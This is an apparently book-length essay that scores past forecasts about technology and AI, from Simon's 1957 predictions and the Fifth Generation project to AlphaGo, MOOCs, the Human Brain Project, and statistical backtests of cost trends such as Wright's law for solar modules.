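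In the June 1998 issue of Red Herring, a technology magazine, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the growth of the internet would slow drastically, and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". When journalists asked him about the prediction in 2013, he remembered it as part of a playful article for the New York Times Magazine, but that was a different piece, from 1996. His mistake shows why it matters to trace a quotation to its source even when its author is alive to explain it.

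This is an effect claim with a seven-year horizon, and it was wrong. By 2005 about two-thirds of American adults were online. From 1995 to 2004 US output per hour grew about twice as fast as in the two decades before, and economists attribute much of the improvement to information technology, though they can't easily separate the internet from computers in general. Krugman's mistake was to assume that the internet's small early effect would stay small. Still, his forecast looked less wrong in 2005 than it does today. Online shops had only about 2.5% of US retail sales in 2005, compared with around 16% twenty years later.

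### Why factories gained so little from electricity at first

In 1987 Solow, who had served on the automation commission two decades earlier, said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that electricity had once posed the same puzzle.

Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first stations.

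The delay had much to do with how steam-powered factories worked. One large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners had to place machines near a shaft, often on several floors of a heavy building, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many of the first owners to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel, but the factories worked much as before.

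The greater benefit came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order in which work passed between them, use light single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the rest. An owner usually needed a new factory to get all these benefits. Scrapping a sound steam-powered factory rarely paid, so the change had to wait until old plants wore out or new industries expanded. Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available, and engineers had to learn how to design such factories. These conditions came together after the First World War. David found that the growth in motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

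That result is a correlation, and other changes in the 1920s, such as better management, went along with the new motors. One historical case also can't supply a standard delay for every technology. The 1966 commission cited a study of 20 innovations in which the average time from discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after the Second World War. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress added perhaps five more years before a large effect on the economy. It drew a practical rule from this, that most discoveries which would matter economically within ten years were already in commercial development. (Later measurements cover many more technologies.)

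David's account implies that the lag will be shorter when users can add a technology to equipment they already own. A chatbot needs only a phone or computer, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy a fleet. The lag should also be shorter when new firms can enter a market and organise work around the technology from the start, because they have no old plant or routines to protect. Falling prices also shorten the lag, as they did with electricity, and so does a supply of people who know how to redesign the work.

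AI could also shorten the lag in a way that electric motors could not, because a good enough system might help a firm redesign its processes, write the software that connects them and train the staff. Whether that would cut the lag from decades to a few years depends on how much of the delay comes from working out what to do. Hospitals would still need somebody to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and a city would still want evidence that driverless cars are safe before allowing thousands of them on its streets.

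## Case histories: predictions about thinking machines and human minds

Forecasts about jobs depend on what machines will be able to do. AI researchers began publishing predictions about this in the 1950s, when their field was barely two years old, and some of them looked ten years ahead. Other people promised to change how humans learn, or to copy the human brain, within about ten years.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

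On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, a social scientist who had taken up computing, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He and Allen Newell had recently helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in formal logic. The published speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

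They had little evidence to go on. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. One could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, one played fairly good checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess.

The deadline was November 1967. The table gives the earliest date a generous grader could defend and the date a stricter one might choose.

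| Prediction | Generous date | Stricter date | What graders can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 | 2006, or never | Whether one match is enough |
| Important new theorem | 1966 | 1996 or later | Who discovered it, and whether it was important |
| Music of aesthetic value | 1957 | 1980s or 1990s | Who judges, and how good it must be |
| Most psychological theories are programs | By 1967 | Never | The word "most" |

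Simon later judged his own predictions generously. In Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), an interview for Omni magazine, he said that all of them except the one about chess had come true within the ten years, though he conceded that one could quibble about the word "most". In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

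His case is weakest for music. He told Stewart that he had played computer-composed pieces to several professional musicians without identifying the music, and that they found it aesthetically interesting. But his 1957 speech already mentioned a computer at the University of Illinois whose music a competent judge had found "aesthetically interesting". By that standard the prediction was true before Simon made it, a fault Luu also found in some of Kurzweil's predictions. Under the published wording, critics had to find considerable value in the music. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, agrees that computers met Simon's standard early, and adds that the composer David Cope's programs later imitated Mozart and Bach well enough to fool professors of music.

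Beeson dates the fulfilment of the theorem prediction to 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which says that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. The logician Alfred Tarski had studied the problem without solving it. EQP ran for eight days and produced a proof that fits on one page. Beeson does not count the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem because the computer only checked 1,476 cases that mathematicians had prepared. In 1966, just inside the deadline, a program derived an equation that settled an open question, but its human user had to notice that it did.

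Colton takes a stricter view in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. Writing after the Robbins proof, he concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Robbins himself had stated the conjecture. AI systems have since proved some open conjectures, but people had posed most of those too, so it is still debatable whether the systems discovered the theorems.

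Shortening the psychology prediction changes its meaning. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it in full, saying that most theories would take the form of programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist ends the quotation at "qualitative statements", which would have made the prediction true from the start, since most psychological theories were already qualitative. Many psychologists did begin to describe thinking as information processing in the 1960s, but most theories in the field never took the predicted form.

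It is easiest to say when the chess prediction came true. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, almost 40 years after the speech. A champion drew with a program in 2002, and another program clearly beat the reigning champion in 2006. Simon attributed the miss to having expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which didn't come. In the 1994 interview he revised his estimate to 40 years, which proved right to the year, though chess programs were already beating grandmasters when he revised it.

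The Scottish chess master David Levy, a sceptic, did much better over ten years than Simon and Newell. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet. Under a strict reading, at most one of Simon and Newell's predictions had come true by their deadline, and that one was already close to true when they made it.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's three to eight

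Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most people cite this from his 1965 book on automation, which puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of old AI forecasts, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980, but the prediction had not come true by either date.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But in economics, people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do every job, because the machines are more valuable elsewhere. Simon introduced the sentence about machines with "technologically" and the one about people with "economically", so he was making separate claims about capability and employment.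 The capability claim was wrong, but the employment claim was much better, since face-to-face services did remain human work.

An even bolder forecast, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, probably does not belong in the record. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. According to the histories Muehlhauser collected, Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations he never saw. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

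None of this proves that Minsky never said anything similar, and his later recollection that he had expected AI in "four to four hundred years" is hard to check. We can instead score his published 1967 prediction that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". It was also too early, but by decades less than the prediction the magazine attributed to him.

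In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design better machines, and so set off an explosion in science, would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Earlier generations had used valves, transistors and increasingly dense chips. The new machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once and programming based on formal logic. Planners wanted a machine that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. They also hoped for systems that could understand speech, interpret images and translate between languages with 90% accuracy,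 using a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

By 1992 the engineers had built much of the hardware, including working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, which by their own account reached the lower end of the speed target. They also had experimental programs for legal reasoning and genetic analysis, but they had not produced the conversation and translation that had attracted most of the attention. Companies had little use for the machines, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap and few programmers wanted to work in the specialised languages. After spending more than $400 million, the government offered the software free to anyone.

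In response to the Fifth Generation project, American companies formed a research consortium and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s. Muehlhauser notes that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, though mostly by selling expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. He argues that the excitement of the 1980s was largely about these systems. Researchers who later searched for published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. The project's failure is therefore good evidence about a large, ambitious engineering plan, but weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

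### What collections of AI predictions can show

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined how AI forecasters did as a group. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance.

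Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%). The predictions cluster in that range, but nearly two-thirds fall outside it. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. That comparison is fragile because a prediction could count as failed only if its date had come by 2012, which excludes nearly all long-range predictions.

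They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of that date, so the data don't support the law.

The study's best-known conclusion was that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Its label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert.

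When Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation, differences appeared. He separated researchers working specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who choose to work on AGI seem to expect it sooner. This could be because they know more or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

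The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same collection. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median for AGI researchers was 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. The data also didn't support the idea that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. If they did, older people would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

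Two other results concern bias. The six predictions made before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Public statements also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

The collection may be biased, because the people who built it knew some forecasters better than others. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

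A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what early researchers believed. Muehlhauser reports that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. If we accept that AI had not reached that level by 2022, more than half were too early, but nearly three-quarters had correctly rejected the 20-year horizon that Simon's claim made famous.

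### Go, where experts expected ten years

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A player usually has far more possible moves than in chess, and it was hard to write a program that could tell who was winning. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go.

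Experts became less pessimistic about computer Go after 2006, when Rémi Coulom and other programmers developed a method called Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out a position many times, partly at random, and then explores the moves that win most often. By March 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, could beat a strong professional if it started with four extra stones. That May, Wired asked him when a program would win without a handicap. He answered "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated about a decade by extrapolating the recent rate of improvement.

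In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, less than two years after Coulom's estimate, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. The estimate was about eight years too late. It would count as wrong even with the tolerance window Mullins used, because for a ten-year forecast made in 2014 that window opens in 2021.

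AlphaGo kept the tree search used by earlier Go programs but chose and judged moves differently. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. It trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. The program could therefore ignore most moves and judge a position without relying only on random games. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

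Bostrom based his estimate on a measured trend, and Coulom knew the subject better than almost anyone. Both estimates were reasonable given the existing method and the small teams then working on Go. When Simon made his chess forecast, he expected a surge of effort that never came. Go did get such a surge when a company with vast computing resources took up the problem, which forecasters had little reason to expect.

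AlphaGo also gives an unusually clear measurement of an AI's effect on human thinking. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a later Go program to grade 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but after AlphaGo it improved, and players tried more new moves. Some of this improvement may come from memorising openings that programs recommend, so it doesn't show that players became better thinkers in general.

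### Schoolbooks, films and online courses

Edison's 1913 claim was also about changing minds, by changing how children learned. That year The Survey magazine invited several educators to watch some of the films his company had made. The philosopher John Dewey worried that pupils would watch things instead of doing them. Experiments at American schools in the early 1920s found that film was better for subjects in which movement mattered, but had no general advantage over other kinds of teaching. The claim about film's capability was partly right, since film could teach, but nobody showed that it could teach every branch of knowledge well.

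Schools bought projectors over the following decades, but teachers used them only occasionally. The historian Larry Cuban attributed this to the cost of films and equipment, the lack of projectors when teachers needed them, and the difficulty of finding a film that fitted the lesson. Teachers also had to learn to run the machines. Textbooks had none of these problems. Film became a supplement to the lesson, and schools were still using classrooms, timetables and textbooks when the ten-year deadline passed and at the end of the century.

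Massive open online courses (MOOCs) removed several of those obstacles. A student with an internet connection could watch lectures at any time and submit exercises for automatic marking. In autumn 2011 about 160,000 people signed up for a free Stanford course on AI, and within a year its co-teacher Sebastian Thrun and several universities had founded platforms for such courses. Thrun suggested that in 50 years only ten institutions would provide higher education, a prediction that is too early to score.

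In November 2013 Clayton Christensen and Michael Horn predicted in the New York Times that online learning would help cause the bottom quarter of colleges "of every tier" to close or merge within 10 to 15 years. By the early 2020s the number of American colleges had fallen by about a sixth, but most of the losses were among for-profit colleges, which also faced tighter regulation and falling enrolment. The forecast runs until 2028, but it has clearly not come true for every tier, and the closures that did happen are hard to attribute to online courses.

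MOOCs succeeded as a product. Coursera, one of the largest platforms, had more than 160 million registered learners by the end of 2024. But few people who register finish. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) studied courses from Harvard and MIT and found that about half of those who registered never started, and only about 3% of participants completed their course in 2017–18. Most learners came from well-off countries. When San José State University tried online courses with students who needed more support, many failed, and the university suspended the trial in 2013.

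The clearest benefit came from a more conventional use, an online master's degree in computer science that Georgia Tech opened in 2014 for about $7,000, a fraction of the campus price. Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019) compared applicants just above and below the admission threshold and found that most of those admitted would not have studied for a degree elsewhere. The course widened access for working adults, but it kept the examinations, the admissions office and the degree.

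### A human brain in ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TED conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain, meaning a detailed computer simulation of one, and that "we can do it in 10 years". He led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which had already simulated about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. He hoped a simulated human brain would help researchers understand and treat mental illness. The prediction therefore combined a capability claim, due in 2019, with an effect claim that had no clear date.

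In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for an expected €1 billion or so in funding over ten years. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the project's management and narrow aims. After a mediator largely agreed with them, the project replaced its leadership and moved away from simulating a whole brain.

Blue Brain's most detailed result before the deadline was a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 2.8 million times as many. A later model, also of rat neurons, contained about 4.2 million. Other groups had simulated far more neurons by simplifying them. In 2013 a team using Japan's K computer ran a network of 1.73 billion, but the connections were random and one second of activity took 40 minutes to compute. A grader would have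 to decide how much biological detail Markram had promised, but none of these simulations was a working human brain.

Faster computers could not solve the main difficulty, which was that researchers had no map of how the neurons in a human brain connect and no measurements of how strongly each connection acts. They had to estimate both from small samples. Even if a simulation were accurate, researchers would still need a way to test whether it behaved like a brain. Go programmers had an easier task in this respect because they could use the result of every game to judge whether their programs had improved.

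The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It left detailed brain atlases, computers designed to work somewhat like neurons, and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. Clinicians began testing personalised brain models to help plan epilepsy surgery, which is useful but much narrower than the medical application Markram had described.

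## Backtests of trend extrapolation

Nick Bostrom extended a measured trend to estimate when a program would win at Go, and his date was about eight years too late. In Mullins's study, however, quantitative trends had the highest hit rate of any method. Neither result shows how far to trust extrapolation, because one is a single case and the other compares methods that were used on different questions. Other researchers have tested fixed rules on the price histories of dozens of technologies.

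### Testing a rule on old data

A backtest, or hindcast, tests a forecasting rule on past data. Suppose we know the price of a product in every year from 1970 to 2000. We fit a rule using only the prices through 1980, forecast each year from 1981 to 2000, and compare the forecasts with the real prices. Then we move the cut-off to 1981 and repeat, continuing one year at a time until the cut-off reaches 1999. This produces 210 forecasts for one product, with horizons from one year to twenty.

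A backtest avoids most of the problems with grading old predictions. Every forecast has a date and a number, and nobody has to wait ten years for the result or argue about what "widely used" means. But the 210 forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The researcher also already knows the outcomes, which can influence the choice of rules and products.

Most backtests of technology costs use one of two rules. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, cost falls exponentially with time at a yearly rate r:

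cost = starting cost × e^(−r × years)

Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, after studying the production costs of airplanes. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The unit cost of Ford's Model T fell by roughly 16% with each doubling, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020). The cost of solar panels falls by about 20% with each doubling, according to Our World in Data, so w is about 0.32.

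Under Wright's law, a government can bring costs down sooner by buying more, whereas under Moore's law costs fall with time regardless of how much anyone buys. But if production grows exponentially, both laws give the same forecast. If cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.31, then cost varies as cumulative production to the power −0.10/0.31, or −0.32, which is Wright's law for solar panels.

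### Six rules and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was a close second. The results were so close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. For the same reason, we can't tell from these data whether making more units causes the price to fall.

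More complicated rules did no better. One that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well but made such poor forecasts that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

A later backtest, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Part of the advantage is artificial, because the researchers used actual later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Forecasts using Wright's law also depend on assumptions about how far experience in one region or with one design lowers costs elsewhere. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that these assumptions can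 change forecasts materially even when the learning rate is the same.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates how wrong a forecast might be by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock that carries into every later year. If a shortage raises the cost this year, the next forecast starts from the higher cost instead of assuming a return to the old trend line.

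The forecaster averages past yearly changes and extends that average from the latest price. Write h for the horizon in years, m for the number of past yearly changes, and K for the typical size of a shock. Over h years the shocks build up a variance of K² × h. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so after h years it adds K² × h²/m. Together:

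error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

With a long record, nearly all of the error in a one-year forecast comes from shocks. When the horizon is as long as the record, shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally, and at longer horizons uncertainty about the trend contributes more. For a ten-year forecast, the expression in brackets is 13 with 33 years of data and 30 with five years.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, mostly using just six years of prices at a time. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to cluster, and the formula worked well once they corrected for this. They chose the strength of the correction to fit the errors, so some agreement was inevitable, but a single number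 had to fit twenty horizons. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons progress was slightly slower than predicted, though there were fewer data to test this.

Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Transistor costs fell by about 39% in a typical year and US milk costs by 2%, and the shocks to transistor costs were about twelve times as large. This adds to Albright's explanation of why forecasts about computing did so well. Computing trends were probably no steadier than others, but they were so fast that even a poor estimate of the rate implied a very large change.

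### A ten-year forecast of solar module prices

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. From 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a trend of −0.10 a year and a typical shock of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore:

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ $0.30

The simple formula gives an error variance of 0.15² × (10 + 10²/33) = 0.29, or a standard deviation of 0.54. About 95% of outcomes should lie within two standard deviations, which is a factor of e^1.08, or 2.95, in either direction, so between $0.10 and $0.89.

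The correction for runs of good and bad years replaces the expression in brackets with:

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

θ measures how far one year's shock carries over into the next, and Farmer and Lafond set it at 0.63. The value rises from 13.0 to 23.5, and the range widens to between $0.07 and $1.29. Even with 33 years of data, the highest price in the range is about 18 times the lowest. The formula gives about one chance in twelve that modules would cost at least as much in 2023 as in 2013. For 2030, Farmer and Lafond's estimate of that probability is lower, about 5%, because the expected fall in price grows faster than the uncertainty.

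Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a price of $0.38 per watt for 2019, or about $0.34 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast for that year was $0.45, so the price fell faster than the trend but stayed well within the range. By 2023, modules sold for less than $0.40 in most markets and for little more than $0.10 in the cheapest, so the ten-year range held as well. One success is weak evidence that such ranges hold 95% of the time, so the tests on many technologies matter more.

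### Experts compared with extrapolation

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert elicitations, which are structured surveys of specialists, with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. They checked forecasts for six technologies, made at most ten years earlier, against costs in 2019. The technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service.

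The actual cost fell within the models' 5–95% range much more often than within the experts'. The models' central forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The researchers do not conclude that models are better in general, because they could compare so few technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

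Expert forecasts often seem overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that actual costs and performance too often fall outside the ranges that experts give. Experts may do better on questions closer to their daily work. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex and customised a design is, and analysts use the ratings to estimate how quickly its cost will fall. In a check on solar power and onshore wind, the method's cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

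In Meng and colleagues' study, the central cost forecasts from both the models and the experts were too high for five of the six technologies. The researchers suggest that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors are not independent, because one change could have lowered several costs at once. Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

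Official projections of solar power were too low for many years. The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* typically showed yearly installations staying level or growing slowly. Actual installations rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to roughly 600 in 2024. In effect, the agency applied a no-change baseline to a quantity that was growing exponentially. The agency describes its projections as scenarios of where current policies would lead, not as forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of any single edition, but people used the scenarios for planning, and the projections were repeatedly too low.

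The problem extended beyond one agency and one technology. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that energy-economy models systematically underestimated the use of renewables and overestimated their costs. pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* reports that battery storage cost about $175 per kilowatt-hour by 2020, compared with around $250 in even the most optimistic projections. For these technologies, forecasts that past progress would continue were too cautious, and forecasts of a slowdown were further off.

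### Trends that end

In 1990 Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 33 megahertz. By the end of 2000 its Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz, about 45 times as fast. Another ten years at that rate would have produced a 68-gigahertz processor in 2010, but Intel's desktop processors that year ran at less than 4 gigahertz. Engineers could still make transistors smaller, but they could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep faster chips from overheating. They put several processor cores on each chip instead, so the number of transistors kept growing after clock speed had almost stopped rising.

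Airliner speeds stopped rising for commercial as well as physical reasons. Cruising speed tripled from about 300 kilometres per hour in the mid-1930s to over 900 in the late 1950s, and another tripling would have brought it close to 3,000 by about 1980. Concorde carried passengers at about 2,200 from 1976, but it used a lot of fuel, and noise rules kept it from flying supersonically over most land. It retired in 2003, and airliners today cruise at around 900.

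Farmer and Lafond's price data include some trends that changed abruptly, and their error estimates account for them. Such breaks were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. But an error range based on the average technology can't show which trend will end next, and growth in processor clock speed would have looked as dependable in 2000 as almost any trend in their data.

A pause in a trend is also hard to distinguish from its end. Nagy and colleagues made a solar forecast from data ending in 2009, when costs had been rising for several years, partly because materials had become more expensive. Industry experts correctly expected the rise to be temporary. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that solar and onshore wind costs have begun to stabilise, and forecasts slower declines until 2035. We may not know for several years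 whether this is another pause.

Adoption can also keep growing but at a slower rate. The Carbon Tax Center (2020), a campaign group, points out that US vehicle ownership grew exponentially only from about 1900 to 1920, then rose more slowly over the following decades. US solar capacity took three years to double between 2016 and 2019, longer than in earlier years, even though costs were still falling quickly.

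### Selected data and short records

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but kept only the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, leaving out nuclear power, crude oil and corn, among others. They judged improvement over the whole record, so their selection used information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to improve, and someone assessing a young technology can't be sure it is one of them.

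The mix of technologies was also uneven, with chemicals and metals making up 39 of the 53. Many of their price records came from a book published in 1972, so those records stop just before the 1973 oil shock. The shock made many chemicals more expensive to produce and would have severely tested the old trends.

Similar selection happens in informal discussions of a new technology, where people usually cite the measure that is rising fastest and drop it when it stops rising. A forecaster who chose a measure because of its recent growth should expect slower growth later, even if nothing about the technology changes, because part of that growth was probably luck.

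### From a metric to an effect

A correct forecast of a component's price can be a poor guide to the price of the finished product. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (expected error range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11). Their trend implies about 3.5 cents in 2025, or 2.3 cents for large solar plants, which they estimated cost two-thirds as much. Dardour and colleagues report an actual average of 4.4 cents for large plants in 2025, or a little over 3 cents after adjusting for inflation.

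The outcome was within the forecast's range, but the cost of solar electricity fell more slowly than the central estimate, while module prices fell faster than theirs. Farmer and Lafond had noted that the other parts of a solar installation were not getting cheaper as quickly as the modules. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that the cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10% in 2024, but the electricity they produced became 0.6% more expensive, partly because of financing costs. The gap between technical progress and practical results was wider in genome sequencing, where the price collapsed long before most patients benefited.

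### Backtests on AI data

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, where capability usually means a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Extrapolating scores in a straight line works poorly because they cannot exceed 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult expert questions, rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models came out about a year apart, so a straight line through their scores would pass 100% a little over two years after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

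*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used S-shaped curves to deal with this limit. The researchers divided language models into four equal groups, fitted their method to the first and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They tried several ways of predicting a model's benchmark score from its release date. The best one first predicted a summary measure of the model's general ability across several benchmarks, then converted it into a score on the target benchmark. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for one that used ratings from head-to-head comparisons between models.

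That is fairly accurate, but the result is noisy because the researchers counted errors only for the few models that were the best of their time. Each test also covered only forecasts of the next group of models, in a field a few years old. The result therefore supports forecasts over months or perhaps a year, but is weak evidence about ten-year ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale that has no upper limit. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which extrapolates to a gain of 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend and because the rate may already have changed. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete also has no upper limit, but its record is short too.

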